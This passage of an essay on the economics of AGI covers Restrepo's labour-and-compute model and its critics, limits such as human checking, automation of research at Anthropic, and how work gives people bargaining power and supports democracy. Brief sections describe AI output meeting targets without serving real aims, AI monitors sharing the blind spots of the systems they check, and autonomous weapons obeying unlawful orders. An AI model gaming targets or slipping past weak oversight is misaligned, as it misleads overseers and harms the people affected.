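work done = human labour + compute ÷ α

Here α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human labour on that task. AGI means that α is finite for every task, even if it is sometimes very large. Restrepo includes both physical and social work, and uses "compute" for a bundle of inputs that also contains energy. If patients prefer a human therapist, he represents this as a high α, reasoning that they would accept an AI service if it used enough compute.

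His main distinction is between bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the quantity of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. His examples include producing energy, logistics, science, national security and policing. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Hospitality, the arts and judicial work may be supplementary. He offers both lists only as illustrations.

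AI systems eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, even though the principle of comparative advantage seems to suggest that people and AI should specialise as trading countries do. Human labour is limited, while compute keeps growing. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, it would fall further and further behind the rest of the economy, until an extra unit of it was valuable enough to justify using compute for it. Restrepo, in *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of conference slides, compares this imbalance to a world with abundant bread and no wine.

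Once AI can do all bottleneck work and there is enough compute to use it, labour and compute no longer depend on each other. In the simplest case, in which all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + the sum over all skills of CEU × H)

Q is the total amount of compute and A is the output that one more unit of it produces. H is the number of people with a given skill. CEU, short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to reproduce the most demanding task that a person with that skill can do. People specialise in that task because it is where they save the most compute. Their wage is what the saved compute would have produced elsewhere:

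wage = A × CEU

If replacing an engineer for an hour took 50 units of compute, and each unit could produce $2 of output elsewhere, the engineer would earn $100 an hour. A general improvement in algorithms would not reduce this wage. If every task took half as much compute, each unit would produce twice as much, and A × CEU would stay the same. Engineers' wages would fall if AI improved faster at engineering than at other work.

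People may still do some supplementary work without competition from AI, but their wages are still capped. If wages rose above the cost of automating the work, firms would automate it. These jobs can therefore be stable, but their wages can't keep rising with output.

Labour's share can be no higher than the human part of all the computing capacity in the economy:

labour share ≤ sum of CEU × H ÷ (Q + sum of CEU × H)

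As compute grows and the number of people does not, this ceiling on labour's share tends to zero. Restrepo roughly estimates that the world's computers can perform 10^21 arithmetic operations per second (flops), that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18, and that the long-run limit for computers may be about 10^54. By these figures, existing computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Eight billion brains would have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of today's computers, so the ceiling is still almost 100%. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match all human brains in 16 to 23 years, and the ceiling would then be 50%. Ten more doublings would lower it to about 0.1%.

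The limit of zero does not depend on these numbers, but the timing does. The brain is a poor guide to the timing because an AI system might do an accountant's job with far less computing than the accountant's brain does, and labour's share would then fall sooner.

Labour's share of income can fall quickly once compute drives growth. Suppose workers together earn 60 and the owners of compute earn 40, and that labour income stays at 60 while compute income grows by 30% a year. After ten years, compute income is about 551 and labour's share is about 10%. After twenty years, compute income is about 7,602 and labour's share is under 1%, even though workers' total pay has not fallen. If labour income instead grew by 10% a year, workers would earn almost seven times as much after twenty years, but their share would still be only about 5%.

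How people experience the transition depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If AI can already do the work but compute is short, firms automate the least demanding tasks first, people move gradually to others, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as someone finds out how. Pay can then drop suddenly, and it always drops when the last task that only a particular group of workers could do is automated, because they lose the premium they earned for being irreplaceable. Workers whose tasks cannot yet be automated can meanwhile earn a great deal. Korinek and Suh's table above illustrates this second path, since the capital is there from the start and only the range of tasks it can do changes.

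### The assumptions behind the result

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's chapter, praise its approach and question four parts of it, starting with the definition of AGI. They point out that compute can't replace an athlete, because people watch sport to see humans struggle and achieve. They add that this may not matter much, because output can grow without limit if AI can do a subset of tasks sufficient for growth. Restrepo's premise is therefore stronger than he needs. In his slides, he argues that even an art form everyone valued infinitely would support rising wages only for a select few.

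Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, finds that labour's share settles at a positive constant if there is at least one essential physical task that AI can never do and the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work is 1. If the task is just very expensive to automate, labour's share still goes to zero, but later.

Thompson and colleagues' second objection is to Restrepo's assumption of constant returns to scale in labour and compute. Rare earth minerals or energy could limit growth even if AI did all the work. Restrepo's function also combines production with what consumers want, which changes as people get richer and spend more on, for example, healthcare and education. Scarce minerals would slow growth but do little to restore labour's share, since the income would go to whoever owned the minerals.

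They are more sceptical of Restrepo's claim that workers as a group gain from AGI. He imagines a small, representative group of workers who live apart from AI and produce as people did before it existed. With constant returns, they would produce as much per person as people did before AI. A competitive economy already employs everyone where they add most, so moving the group out can't raise total output. The workers must therefore add at least as much in the AGI economy as they would apart from it, and in a competitive market their wages reflect that. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument assumes labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, since otherwise the separate group would have to compete with AI for land and energy. The argument also concerns total wages, so particular groups can still lose.

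Thompson and colleagues object that the starting point is an economy with no automation at all, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. In the table based on Korinek and Suh's equations, the wage is 1 when people do everything and 1 again when machines can do everything, so Restrepo's claim only just holds. But a worker who started at the peak, when machines could do 70% of tasks, would lose almost 80% of their pay. Nobody knows where a real economy is on such a curve.

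Their last objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. According to figures they reproduce, annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. If hardware and algorithms stop getting more efficient, more compute means proportionally more spending, and firms might stop adding it before people become replaceable. This is a serious point about timing, although some of the evidence for it is out of date. They cited a best AI score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of finding and applying unfamiliar rules, as a sign that some abilities might need vastly more compute, but later systems have scored well above that.

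The disappearance of labour's share of income therefore depends on two assumptions, that AI can do every kind of work that growth depends on and that compute keeps growing far beyond the equivalent of human labour. Decent wages depend on two other assumptions, that other inputs are not too scarce and that employers pay workers what they add to output, and either pair could hold without the other.

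### Low pay and lost leverage are different outcomes

The output that would be lost if everyone stopped working is a better measure of the economic leverage people get from their work than the wage or labour's share. In the first worked example, with one unit of capital per worker, output would fall by 84%, although labour's share is 60%. With 100 units per worker, it would fall by 24%, although the share is 13%. The loss is larger than the share because the wage reflects what the last hour of work adds, and earlier hours add more.

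In Restrepo's long-run economy, where every bottleneck is automated and labour and compute add up, the output lost if everyone stopped working equals labour's share. If all workers in the example with 60 and 40 went on strike after twenty years, output would drop by less than 1%, and growth of 30% a year would make up the loss in about eleven days. Yet people can lose nearly all the leverage that comes from their work without becoming poor. Just before the strike, these workers would earn as much as they had twenty years earlier, or almost seven times as much in the variant with growing wages.

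Workers can also become poorer and keep much of their leverage. Suppose Korinek and Suh's model economy has ten units of capital per worker and machines can do 95% of tasks. The wage has fallen by almost 80% from its peak and labour's share of output is 9%, but output would still drop to zero if nobody worked, because only people can do the remaining 5% of tasks. That leverage would be hard to use, because about 55% of the workforce would be enough to do those tasks. A strike by a third of workers would achieve little if the others took their places.

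Thompson and colleagues describe how lost leverage could still cause poverty. They suggest that if shareholders in AI firms gained overwhelming political power, workers might no longer receive the value of what they add to output, and many people might depend on transfers. Restrepo calculates wages by assuming a competitive market in which employers must bid for labour, but his equations do not explain who would keep that market competitive once its most powerful participants had little need for workers.

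## What may keep human work necessary

In the models above, people stay indispensable as long as the rest of production depends on at least one task that machines cannot do. Such tasks might include checking what AI systems produce, doing manual work, and taking legal responsibility for decisions. Some customers also want to deal with a person, and many firms are slow to reorganise. These limits differ in strength, and a different change would remove each of them.

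### Checking what machines produce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that once AI can do most work cheaply, the scarce factor will be people's capacity to check it. Their model gives every task two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ effective computing power

cost to check = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

Effective computing power combines hardware with the knowledge that machines can reuse. The feedback delay is the time a mistake takes to show, perhaps milliseconds for faulty code and years for an investment in a start-up. A long delay makes checking expensive even if the inspection is short, because the expert who approves the work is responsible for it during the whole delay. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often predict failures.

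A firm automates a task when automation costs less than the worker's wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than it is willing to spend on avoiding errors. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

That zone tends to grow, because investors can keep adding computing power while experts learn no faster than before. Suppose machines start out cheaper than people at 40% of tasks, and people can afford to check half of all tasks, whether easy or hard to automate. If feedback delays are spread evenly, the model gives these results:

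| Computing power | Cheaper by machine | Cheaper by machine, affordable to check | Cheaper by machine, too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Doubled | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 2.5 times or more | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 times or more, with a fifth less expert experience | 100% | 40% | 60% |

The last row reflects what Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". Beginners become experts by doing routine work, so if machines take over that work, fewer people will learn enough to check the machines' output. Practice in simulations could partly make up for this. Experts also undermine their own position, since their corrections become training data for the systems they supervise.

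When the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of checking it, firms that bear little of the loss from errors use AI without checking its output. Measured output rises, but some of it meets targets without giving people what they wanted. Catalini and colleagues conclude, contrary to Restrepo, that "humans will indeed be missed".

The model implies only that society would benefit from more human checking, not that firms would pay for it. A firm that faces no liability cuts its spending on checks to the minimum and keeps producing. Human checkers keep their jobs mainly where courts, regulators or insurers make errors expensive. The model also gives inconsistent results when expertise declines. Checking becomes more expensive in the main version, but the same formula makes it cheaper in an extension where wages rise faster than experience.

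AI can already do some of the checking. Verifying a mathematical proof, for example, is far easier than finding one. In other areas, Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking can create false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in one task out of 100. A checker that misses one error in 20 lets through one bad result in 2,000 tasks. If it misses half of the errors because it makes the same mistakes, that rises to one in 200. In their model, Catalini and colleagues assume how strongly such errors overlap rather than estimating it. Using different AI systems, or testing results against the physical world, would reduce the overlap.

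Some companies already leave most monitoring to machines. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for further examination. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. These are safety checks, and engineers also look at the work as they use it.

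The need for human checking still seriously limits automation where a rare mistake can do great harm. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that even if a system is right 99% of the time, people may have to check all of its work. Much of this limit would disappear if AI checkers made mistakes independently of the systems they checked, or if firms decided to accept the errors.

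### Physical work, law, preference and slow adoption

Copying software costs almost nothing, whereas every robot takes materials and factory time to build and needs maintenance. Today's industrial robots mostly repeat set movements in places designed around them, and *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) treats them as lasting physical capacity rather than fully autonomous agents. Building sites and kitchens are much less predictable. Tawil expects construction and food service jobs to be safe for the immediate future, and notes that reliable self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

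Physical work is probably the strongest limit at present, because everything else depends on it, including the data centres that run AI. Cheap robots that could work in places built for people would remove this limit. Developers are already gathering the data to train them. A photograph in Tawil's review shows humanoid robots following technicians at a centre in Shaoxing, China, to learn job skills.

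Legal duties can require a person even when a machine does the job better. Licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict which tasks AI may perform, and it is often unclear who is liable for its mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect doctors and engineers to increasingly be paid for taking responsibility for a machine's work. This role may need few people, because a rule that requires a responsible doctor does not necessarily limit how many patients the doctor signs for. Legislators could also drop the requirement, or accept a well-funded company in place of a named professional. Catalini and colleagues think firms will compete to sell insured results, which would make that substitution easier.

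Customers might still prefer human workers however capable machines become. Theatre audiences pay partly because a human performance can go wrong, and Catalini and colleagues expect human involvement to become a status symbol as machine-made goods get cheaper. The preference would weaken if tastes changed or if customers could no longer tell whether they were dealing with a person. Customers would also need money to act on it, so if most people lost their earnings, therapists and waiters would depend on clients who owned the machines or received transfers.

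Slow adoption is the most temporary of the limits. Companies keep their data in incompatible old systems, and managers have to redesign jobs before AI is very useful. Factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity. According to Tawil, many trials of AI at drive-through restaurants have failed, and demand for radiologists has grown. But competition can shorten the delay, because new firms have no old systems to replace. Tawil cites an experiment by researchers at INSEAD and Harvard Business School in which start-ups randomly chosen for training in how to use AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as similar firms.

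### Three camps in the labour debate

Tawil divides opinion about AI and jobs into three camps, which disagree largely about how long these limits will last.

The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. This assumes that AI will keep improving quickly and that firms will adopt it with little friction. They also think too few new jobs will appear. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-service tills and one supervisor. Productivity rises, but the shop has no new work for the other three.

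The "patient" expect the change to take several decades. They assume that AI will keep doing poorly on long and unfamiliar tasks, that it will stay unreliable, and that organisations will change slowly. Some still expect very large effects eventually.

The "excited" expect AI to create more work than it eliminates. This depends on the gains being spent on things that only people can do, or that customers want people to do, rather than on further automation. Cheaper services can also increase demand. Tawil cites a study in which Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products. But demand has limits. Halving the price of legal services might not double the amount of litigation firms pursue, and in agriculture, productivity grew so much faster than demand that employment collapsed.

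People who expect AI to replace human labour soon and people who expect it to take longer could both cite tests from the spring of 2026. On 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval, which covers work that takes professionals seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a person's 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take several days, the best system matched the human standard on only about 4% of them.

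Newer test results have weakened some of the patient camp's evidence. Tawil also cites ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, as a sign that AI's success at coding might be an exception. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. This does less to weaken the arguments about reliability and adoption, because a high test score does not show that a system is reliable or that it will be widely adopted.

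### Where automation has gone furthest

AI companies have automated more of their own work than most employers have. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. The company also disclosed that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

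Claude's part in research is smaller but has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to IT之家, staff drew about 15,000 tasks from the company's July work records and other documents. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the task while people gave broad instructions and supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

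Research has sped up much less than code output has grown. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

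Forty-five times as much code therefore came with about twice the progress. Some of the extra code probably has little value, but the difference also fits Jones's weak-links argument that the tasks people still do limit overall progress. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. That may change soon, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

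Human judgement about what to try next may not remain a bottleneck either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research projects. Claude matched the human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic's figures are a poor guide to the whole economy. Programmers work entirely on computers and usually need no licence. A test can often show within seconds whether their code runs, so what Catalini and colleagues call the feedback delay is close to zero, while a teacher or a town planner may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Anthropic's staff also know Claude unusually well and can redesign their work around it without waiting for a supplier. The research index also relies on Claude to rate its own share of the work.

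AI's success also varies with the kind of task. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that Claude succeeded less often as tasks became longer. It was proficient in large parts of some occupations, such as data entry, but less so in others. Automating tasks also does not immediately eliminate the job. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed were rising in February 2026, when AI already wrote a lot of software.

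For other industries, the speed of this change is more relevant than the level of automation reached. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, so a low level of automation in another industry is weak evidence that it will stay low.

### When people might become replaceable

Forecasts of full automation still differ by more than a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

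Legg forecasts "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, while Erdil forecasts full automation, which also requires robots, enough compute to do everyone's work, and firms willing to use them. Legg could be right about 2028 and Erdil about 2040. People would then spend more than a decade working alongside machines that could match them at most desk work.

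Tawil cites Patel for the patient camp's argument that AI cannot learn on the job as people do, but Patel has moved towards the earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz goes further on AI research. He argues that naively extrapolating METR's findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. By contrast, academic economists in a survey Tawil cites expected much better AI by 2030 but no dramatic change in economic outcomes.

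### Indispensable work and work that merely remains

As in the earlier strike examples, people's leverage depends on what output would stop without their work and on how quickly and cheaply someone else or a machine could take over. No particular percentage of human work is enough to preserve that leverage.

Suppose an economy produces $100 million of output a day, including $10 million from 40,000 people in restaurants and theatres, whose customers prefer human service. Another 200 people keep the power stations running and together earn $100,000 a day. If all the restaurant and theatre workers stayed at home, output would fall by a tenth, but without the power station workers it would soon fall to almost nothing.

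The technicians' leverage also depends on how quickly and cheaply machines could replace them. If machines could take over immediately for $2 million a day, the owners would never pay the technicians more than that, however much a shutdown would cost. If the changeover took ten days, the technicians could threaten the owners with up to $1 billion in lost output. Restrepo's bottleneck work therefore does not always give workers leverage, because growth can depend on work that AI can do.

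By this standard, physical work gives people the most leverage today, at least where it keeps power, transport or food supplies going. Human checking gives leverage only if firms cannot operate without it, and a legal duty gives leverage only while the law stands. Customers' preference for people could provide millions of jobs but very little leverage, which weakens the excited camp's view as a reassurance about power. Slow adoption temporarily preserves the leverage people already have.

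The number of people who do the indispensable work also matters. Doubling the technicians' pay would cost the owners another $100,000 a day, or 0.1% of output. That might be enough to keep the power on, but it would not help the 40,000 people in restaurants and theatres.

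## How being needed gives people bargaining power

People have bargaining power over anyone who would lose more by refusing them than by giving way. Work gives people this power in several ways. Employees can strike, or leave and take what they know with them. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and wage earners can choose where to spend their money. These kinds of leverage affect employers, rulers and sellers respectively, so automation could remove one long before another.

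### Going on strike

An employer gives in to strikers when the strike costs more than the concession. Suppose 100 workers strike for a raise that would cost their factory $2,000 a day, and the strike costs the factory $50,000 a day after subtracting the wages it saves. Ten days of the strike would cost as much as 250 days of the raise, so the owner has good reason to settle. If machines kept most of the production going, so that the factory lost only $500 a day, ten days of the strike would cost as much as two and a half days of the raise. The strikers would still lose all their pay, and would probably give in first.

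Partial automation can give more bargaining power to the few workers left at an indispensable step, like the power station technicians in the earlier example. The workers whom machines have replaced lose their bargaining power because they no longer have any work to withhold.

### Knowledge that stays in people's heads

Employees can also bargain with what they know. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explained why in their work on incomplete contracts. No contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. Owners can also get a larger share of the income by threatening to take the asset elsewhere.

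*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) applies this to knowledge. A firm can buy a machine but not the knowledge in an employee's head, because nobody can learn everything another person knows and the law does not allow people to sell that knowledge outright. Someone with indispensable knowledge can therefore demand "not only higher income but also a voice in decision-making".

Suppose a café earns $1,000 a day before paying its experienced manager, and would earn $400 without her. She could make $100 a day elsewhere. Together, she and the owner make $500 more than they would apart. If they split that gain equally, she gets $350 and the owner $650. Software then records what she knows about suppliers and regular customers, so the café could now earn $880 without her. The gain from working together shrinks to $20 and her pay to $110, although she is as good at the job as before. She also has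 less say, because if the owner overruled her and drove her out, he would now lose $10 a day instead of $250.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model the same change in a company with a headquarters and local managers. Managers who own their branches put more effort into learning what local customers want, because they would keep some of the benefit if they fell out with headquarters. Central ownership makes it easier to coordinate the branches. With two branches, central ownership is sure to produce more if:

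coordination gain > 1 + 3 × autonomy

The coordination gain is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. Autonomy is the fraction of that value the manager could obtain alone. If autonomy is 0.2, the coordination gain has to exceed 1.6.

This condition applies only once the managers' knowledge can be transferred to others. Until then, headquarters can't use a branch properly without its manager, and it is more efficient for managers to own the branches. Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against central planning in 1945. AI helps headquarters record local knowledge and process more of it. With ten branches and the same autonomy in both cases, headquarters needs a coordination gain of about 2.5 if it can follow only five branches, but only about 1.24 if it can follow all ten.

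The best evidence that software can take decisions away from employees predates modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and even hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point out that the four largest firms' share of US retailing has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, but this is weaker evidence because a large chain can leave its managers plenty of discretion.

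Goldfarb's published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that knowledge could just as well move the other way, from headquarters to local businesses. Much of what makes a franchise work, such as marketing skill and supply chains, is known at headquarters. A restaurant owner with good AI might be able to forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. This depends on wide access to AI and on competition between its developers. The argument is a strong objection to the prediction that companies will centralise, but it does little to protect the café manager's bargaining power. She can't charge her employer, or a rival across the street, for knowledge that anyone can get from software.

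### The Turing Trap

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks the ambition to imitate people has drawn too much effort into automation, in which machines do what people already do. He contrasts this with augmentation, which lets people do things they could not do before. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines made pilots so productive, and flying so popular, that airlines hired more pilots. In his view, augmentation mattered far more than automation for most of the past two centuries, during which median wages rose more than tenfold.

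Workers whose abilities are augmented by machines remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what they help produce. Workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power in both the labour market and politics, which makes it harder for them to change the policies that encourage automation. This can become a trap, a stable situation in which "those without power have no way to improve their outcomes".

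Researchers, managers and legislators all have reasons to favour AI that replaces workers. Human abilities give researchers a list of targets, and managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign the business. Legislators in the United States have taxed wages more heavily than investment gains, with top federal rates in 2021 of 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson thinks the focus on replacing workers is a mistake even on economic grounds, because most of the value created since ancient times has come from new goods and services. If the ancient Greeks had automated sheep herding, pottery and bloodletting, they would have had a lot of leisure but nothing like modern living standards.

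Brynjolfsson acknowledges that a fully automated economy could still share its output widely, but he worries that people who lived on redistribution would be in a weak position if someone proposed to cut it. Employees whose pay is halved can leave and deprive the employer of their work, but people whose payments are halved have no work to withhold. They depend on law, on the conscience of those who control the technology, or on those people's fear of unrest. Brynjolfsson cites the history of free trade as a warning. Economists proposed compensating the workers who lost out, but the winners became powerful and reneged. This history also weakens his argument a little, because the losers, who had lost income and bargaining power at work but could still vote, then helped to bring about import tariffs.

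The line between automation and augmentation is harder to draw than the essay's main argument suggests, as Brynjolfsson admits in a note. Software that lets one lawyer do the work of three augments that lawyer and replaces the other two, unless demand triples. Augmentation also doesn't always give workers bargaining power. A tool that lets any newcomer do a specialist's job makes the newcomer more productive and the specialist easier to replace. If AI becomes able to do nearly all work, keeping people indispensable would mean choosing not to use it for some of that work, and firms that held back would have to compete with firms that didn't.

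### Refusing orders

No ruler can police a country alone. If enough soldiers, police officers or officials refuse an order, the ruler has to withdraw it or risk losing office. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be.

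A coup that needs more people is more likely to fail, even if most of them are loyal to the plotters. Suppose it needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or informing on the others. The chance that all 100 cooperate and keep quiet is about 13%. If machines do most of the work and the plotters need only five people, that chance rises to about 90%. This calculation treats each decision as independent, but real soldiers watch one another, so a single refusal may lead to many more or to none.

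In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. He proposes giving courts or a legal review panel an off switch, or training the weapons themselves to respond to legitimate oversight. He would also ban domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. These proposals are sensible, but an off switch would replace the consent of thousands of soldiers with the consent of a few people, whom a government could more easily dismiss or intimidate.

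A government that needs soldiers and police to carry out its orders is limited by what they are willing to do. It could remove this check by automating their work, and because armies and police forces employ a small part of the workforce, labour's share of income would barely change.

### Spending wages

Sellers have to please customers who can take their money elsewhere. For most people that money comes from work, so this kind of leverage depends on the other kinds. Stiefenhofer (2025) argues in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* that the owners of AI would suffer too if wages disappeared, because their firms would produce more and more goods that few people could afford. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick also expects mass unemployment to reduce consumer spending. If owners need customers, they have a selfish reason to keep people's incomes up.

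The popular argument that owners will need the public as customers is mostly wrong in the long run. *The benevolence of the butcher* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer dr_s on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of an automated factory whose owner pays $100 in tax. The government gives the money to the public, who spend it on the factory's goods. The owner gets the $100 back but has given away the goods. She would do better to trade them with other owners for things she wants. An economy without mass customers could produce data centres, rockets and luxuries for the people who still had money.

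Stiefenhofer has a point in the short run. A supermarket chain can't quickly switch to making rockets, so a sudden collapse in wages could cause a deep slump, and the chain's shareholders would have good reason to lobby for income support. That leverage would last only until the shareholders had moved their money elsewhere.

### Amodei on work and democracy

In his best-known statement on the subject, an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value", and that things become "kind of scary" without that leverage. He also predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. US unemployment is still 4%, but his claim about democracy doesn't depend on his timing.

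In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he instead wrote that democracy is ultimately "backstopped" by the idea that the economy cannot operate without the population as a whole. This is a weaker condition than the one in the interview, because a country might need its workforce as a whole even if it could quickly replace any one worker. The average person would then have very little leverage without organising with others.

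Amodei offers little argument for either version, and says that others have already written about it. His evidence is mostly about wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, or about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk's had already passed that, at roughly $700 billion. Fortunes that large can buy political influence even if everyone has a job, so they are a separate danger from workers' loss of bargaining power.

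Very rich people still seem to worry about the public. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes American billionaires working on their own remedies for inequality because they want to prevent a populist revolt. Amodei advises them to support a well-designed tax, since otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". However, most of the voters they fear still work, so this does not show how much billionaires would worry about voters whose work nobody needed.

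### An attempt to measure economic power

Stiefenhofer also tried to put a number on people's economic power:

human economic power = human wages ÷ (human wages + payments for AGI labour)

The measure is 1 when people do all the work and 0 when machines do all of it. In Stiefenhofer's graph, it falls steeply between those two points, and he concludes that the transition is a "mathematical inevitability".

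Stiefenhofer assumed the steep decline rather than deriving it. His production function multiplies human labour, AGI labour and two kinds of capital together, each raised to a fixed power. In a competitive market, each input receives a fraction of output equal to its exponent. If the exponent is 0.4 for human labour and 0.2 for AGI labour, human economic power stays at two-thirds however much AGI labour firms add. The human wage also rises in this model as firms use more AGI labour. As the number of human workers approaches zero, they become so scarce that their wage rises without limit, whereas Stiefenhofer states that it falls to zero.

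Stiefenhofer then introduced a separate formula in which the human wage shrinks exponentially as AGI does a larger share of the work, at a rate he chooses. When AGI does half of all work, and if its pay eventually reaches the original human wage, a decay rate of 1 leaves people with 61% of economic power and a rate of 5 leaves them with 8%. But he says that the pay of AGI labour typically approaches zero. If it levels off at a hundredth of the original human wage, a decay rate of 5 leaves people with 90% instead of 8%. By this measure, people gain power when the machines that compete with them get cheaper, which can't be right.

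Even with a better formula, the measure would leave out most of what matters. It excludes profits, so it would be 1 in an economy without AGI labour even if 87% of income went to the owners of ordinary machines. It also doesn't account for who owns the AI, who can vote or who can refuse orders. Like labour's share, it measures what people earn rather than what would stop without them. If machines did everything else, the power station technicians could still shut down the economy, even though they would score close to zero.

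### The butcher's benevolence

The title of dr_s's essay refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. According to dr_s, capitalism has made most people richer because owners and workers need each other. Capital multiplies what workers can produce, so without workers it produces nothing. With AGI and capable robots, however, perhaps 10,000 owners could trade among themselves and ignore everyone else. Strikes would fail because nobody would need the strikers' labour, and revolts would fail because robot soldiers would not change sides. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested paying everyone an income from a tax on capital, but dr_s objects that people would then be relying on benevolence.

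Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that labour would eventually have almost no economic value. He disagreed that people would then depend on benevolence, because states collect taxes by threatening force and voters have formal power over the state. But he saw serious problems if governments no longer had to fear a revolt or coup, or to rely on many people's cooperation. Countries would then need stronger formal checks to ensure that an army nominally serving the voters actually did so.

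In reply, dr_s argued that institutions depend on mutual need. Even a tyrant can't kill most of the population, because the state would collapse. Companies have to worry about competitors, boycotts and politicians who need votes. If that need disappeared, institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, until powerful people gradually realised what they could get away with.

Christiano answered that there was never any physical reason to obey a king either, since his subjects could have ignored or executed him. He expected a democracy to be much more stable than the old monarchies even if labour were worth nothing, because it has fewer plausible rivals for power and a better way to settle who governs next. He also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because labour's share of income is 60% rather than zero. dr_s replied that people did execute kings, including Charles I and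 Louis XVI, and that feudalism collapsed once industry and firearms made it obsolete.

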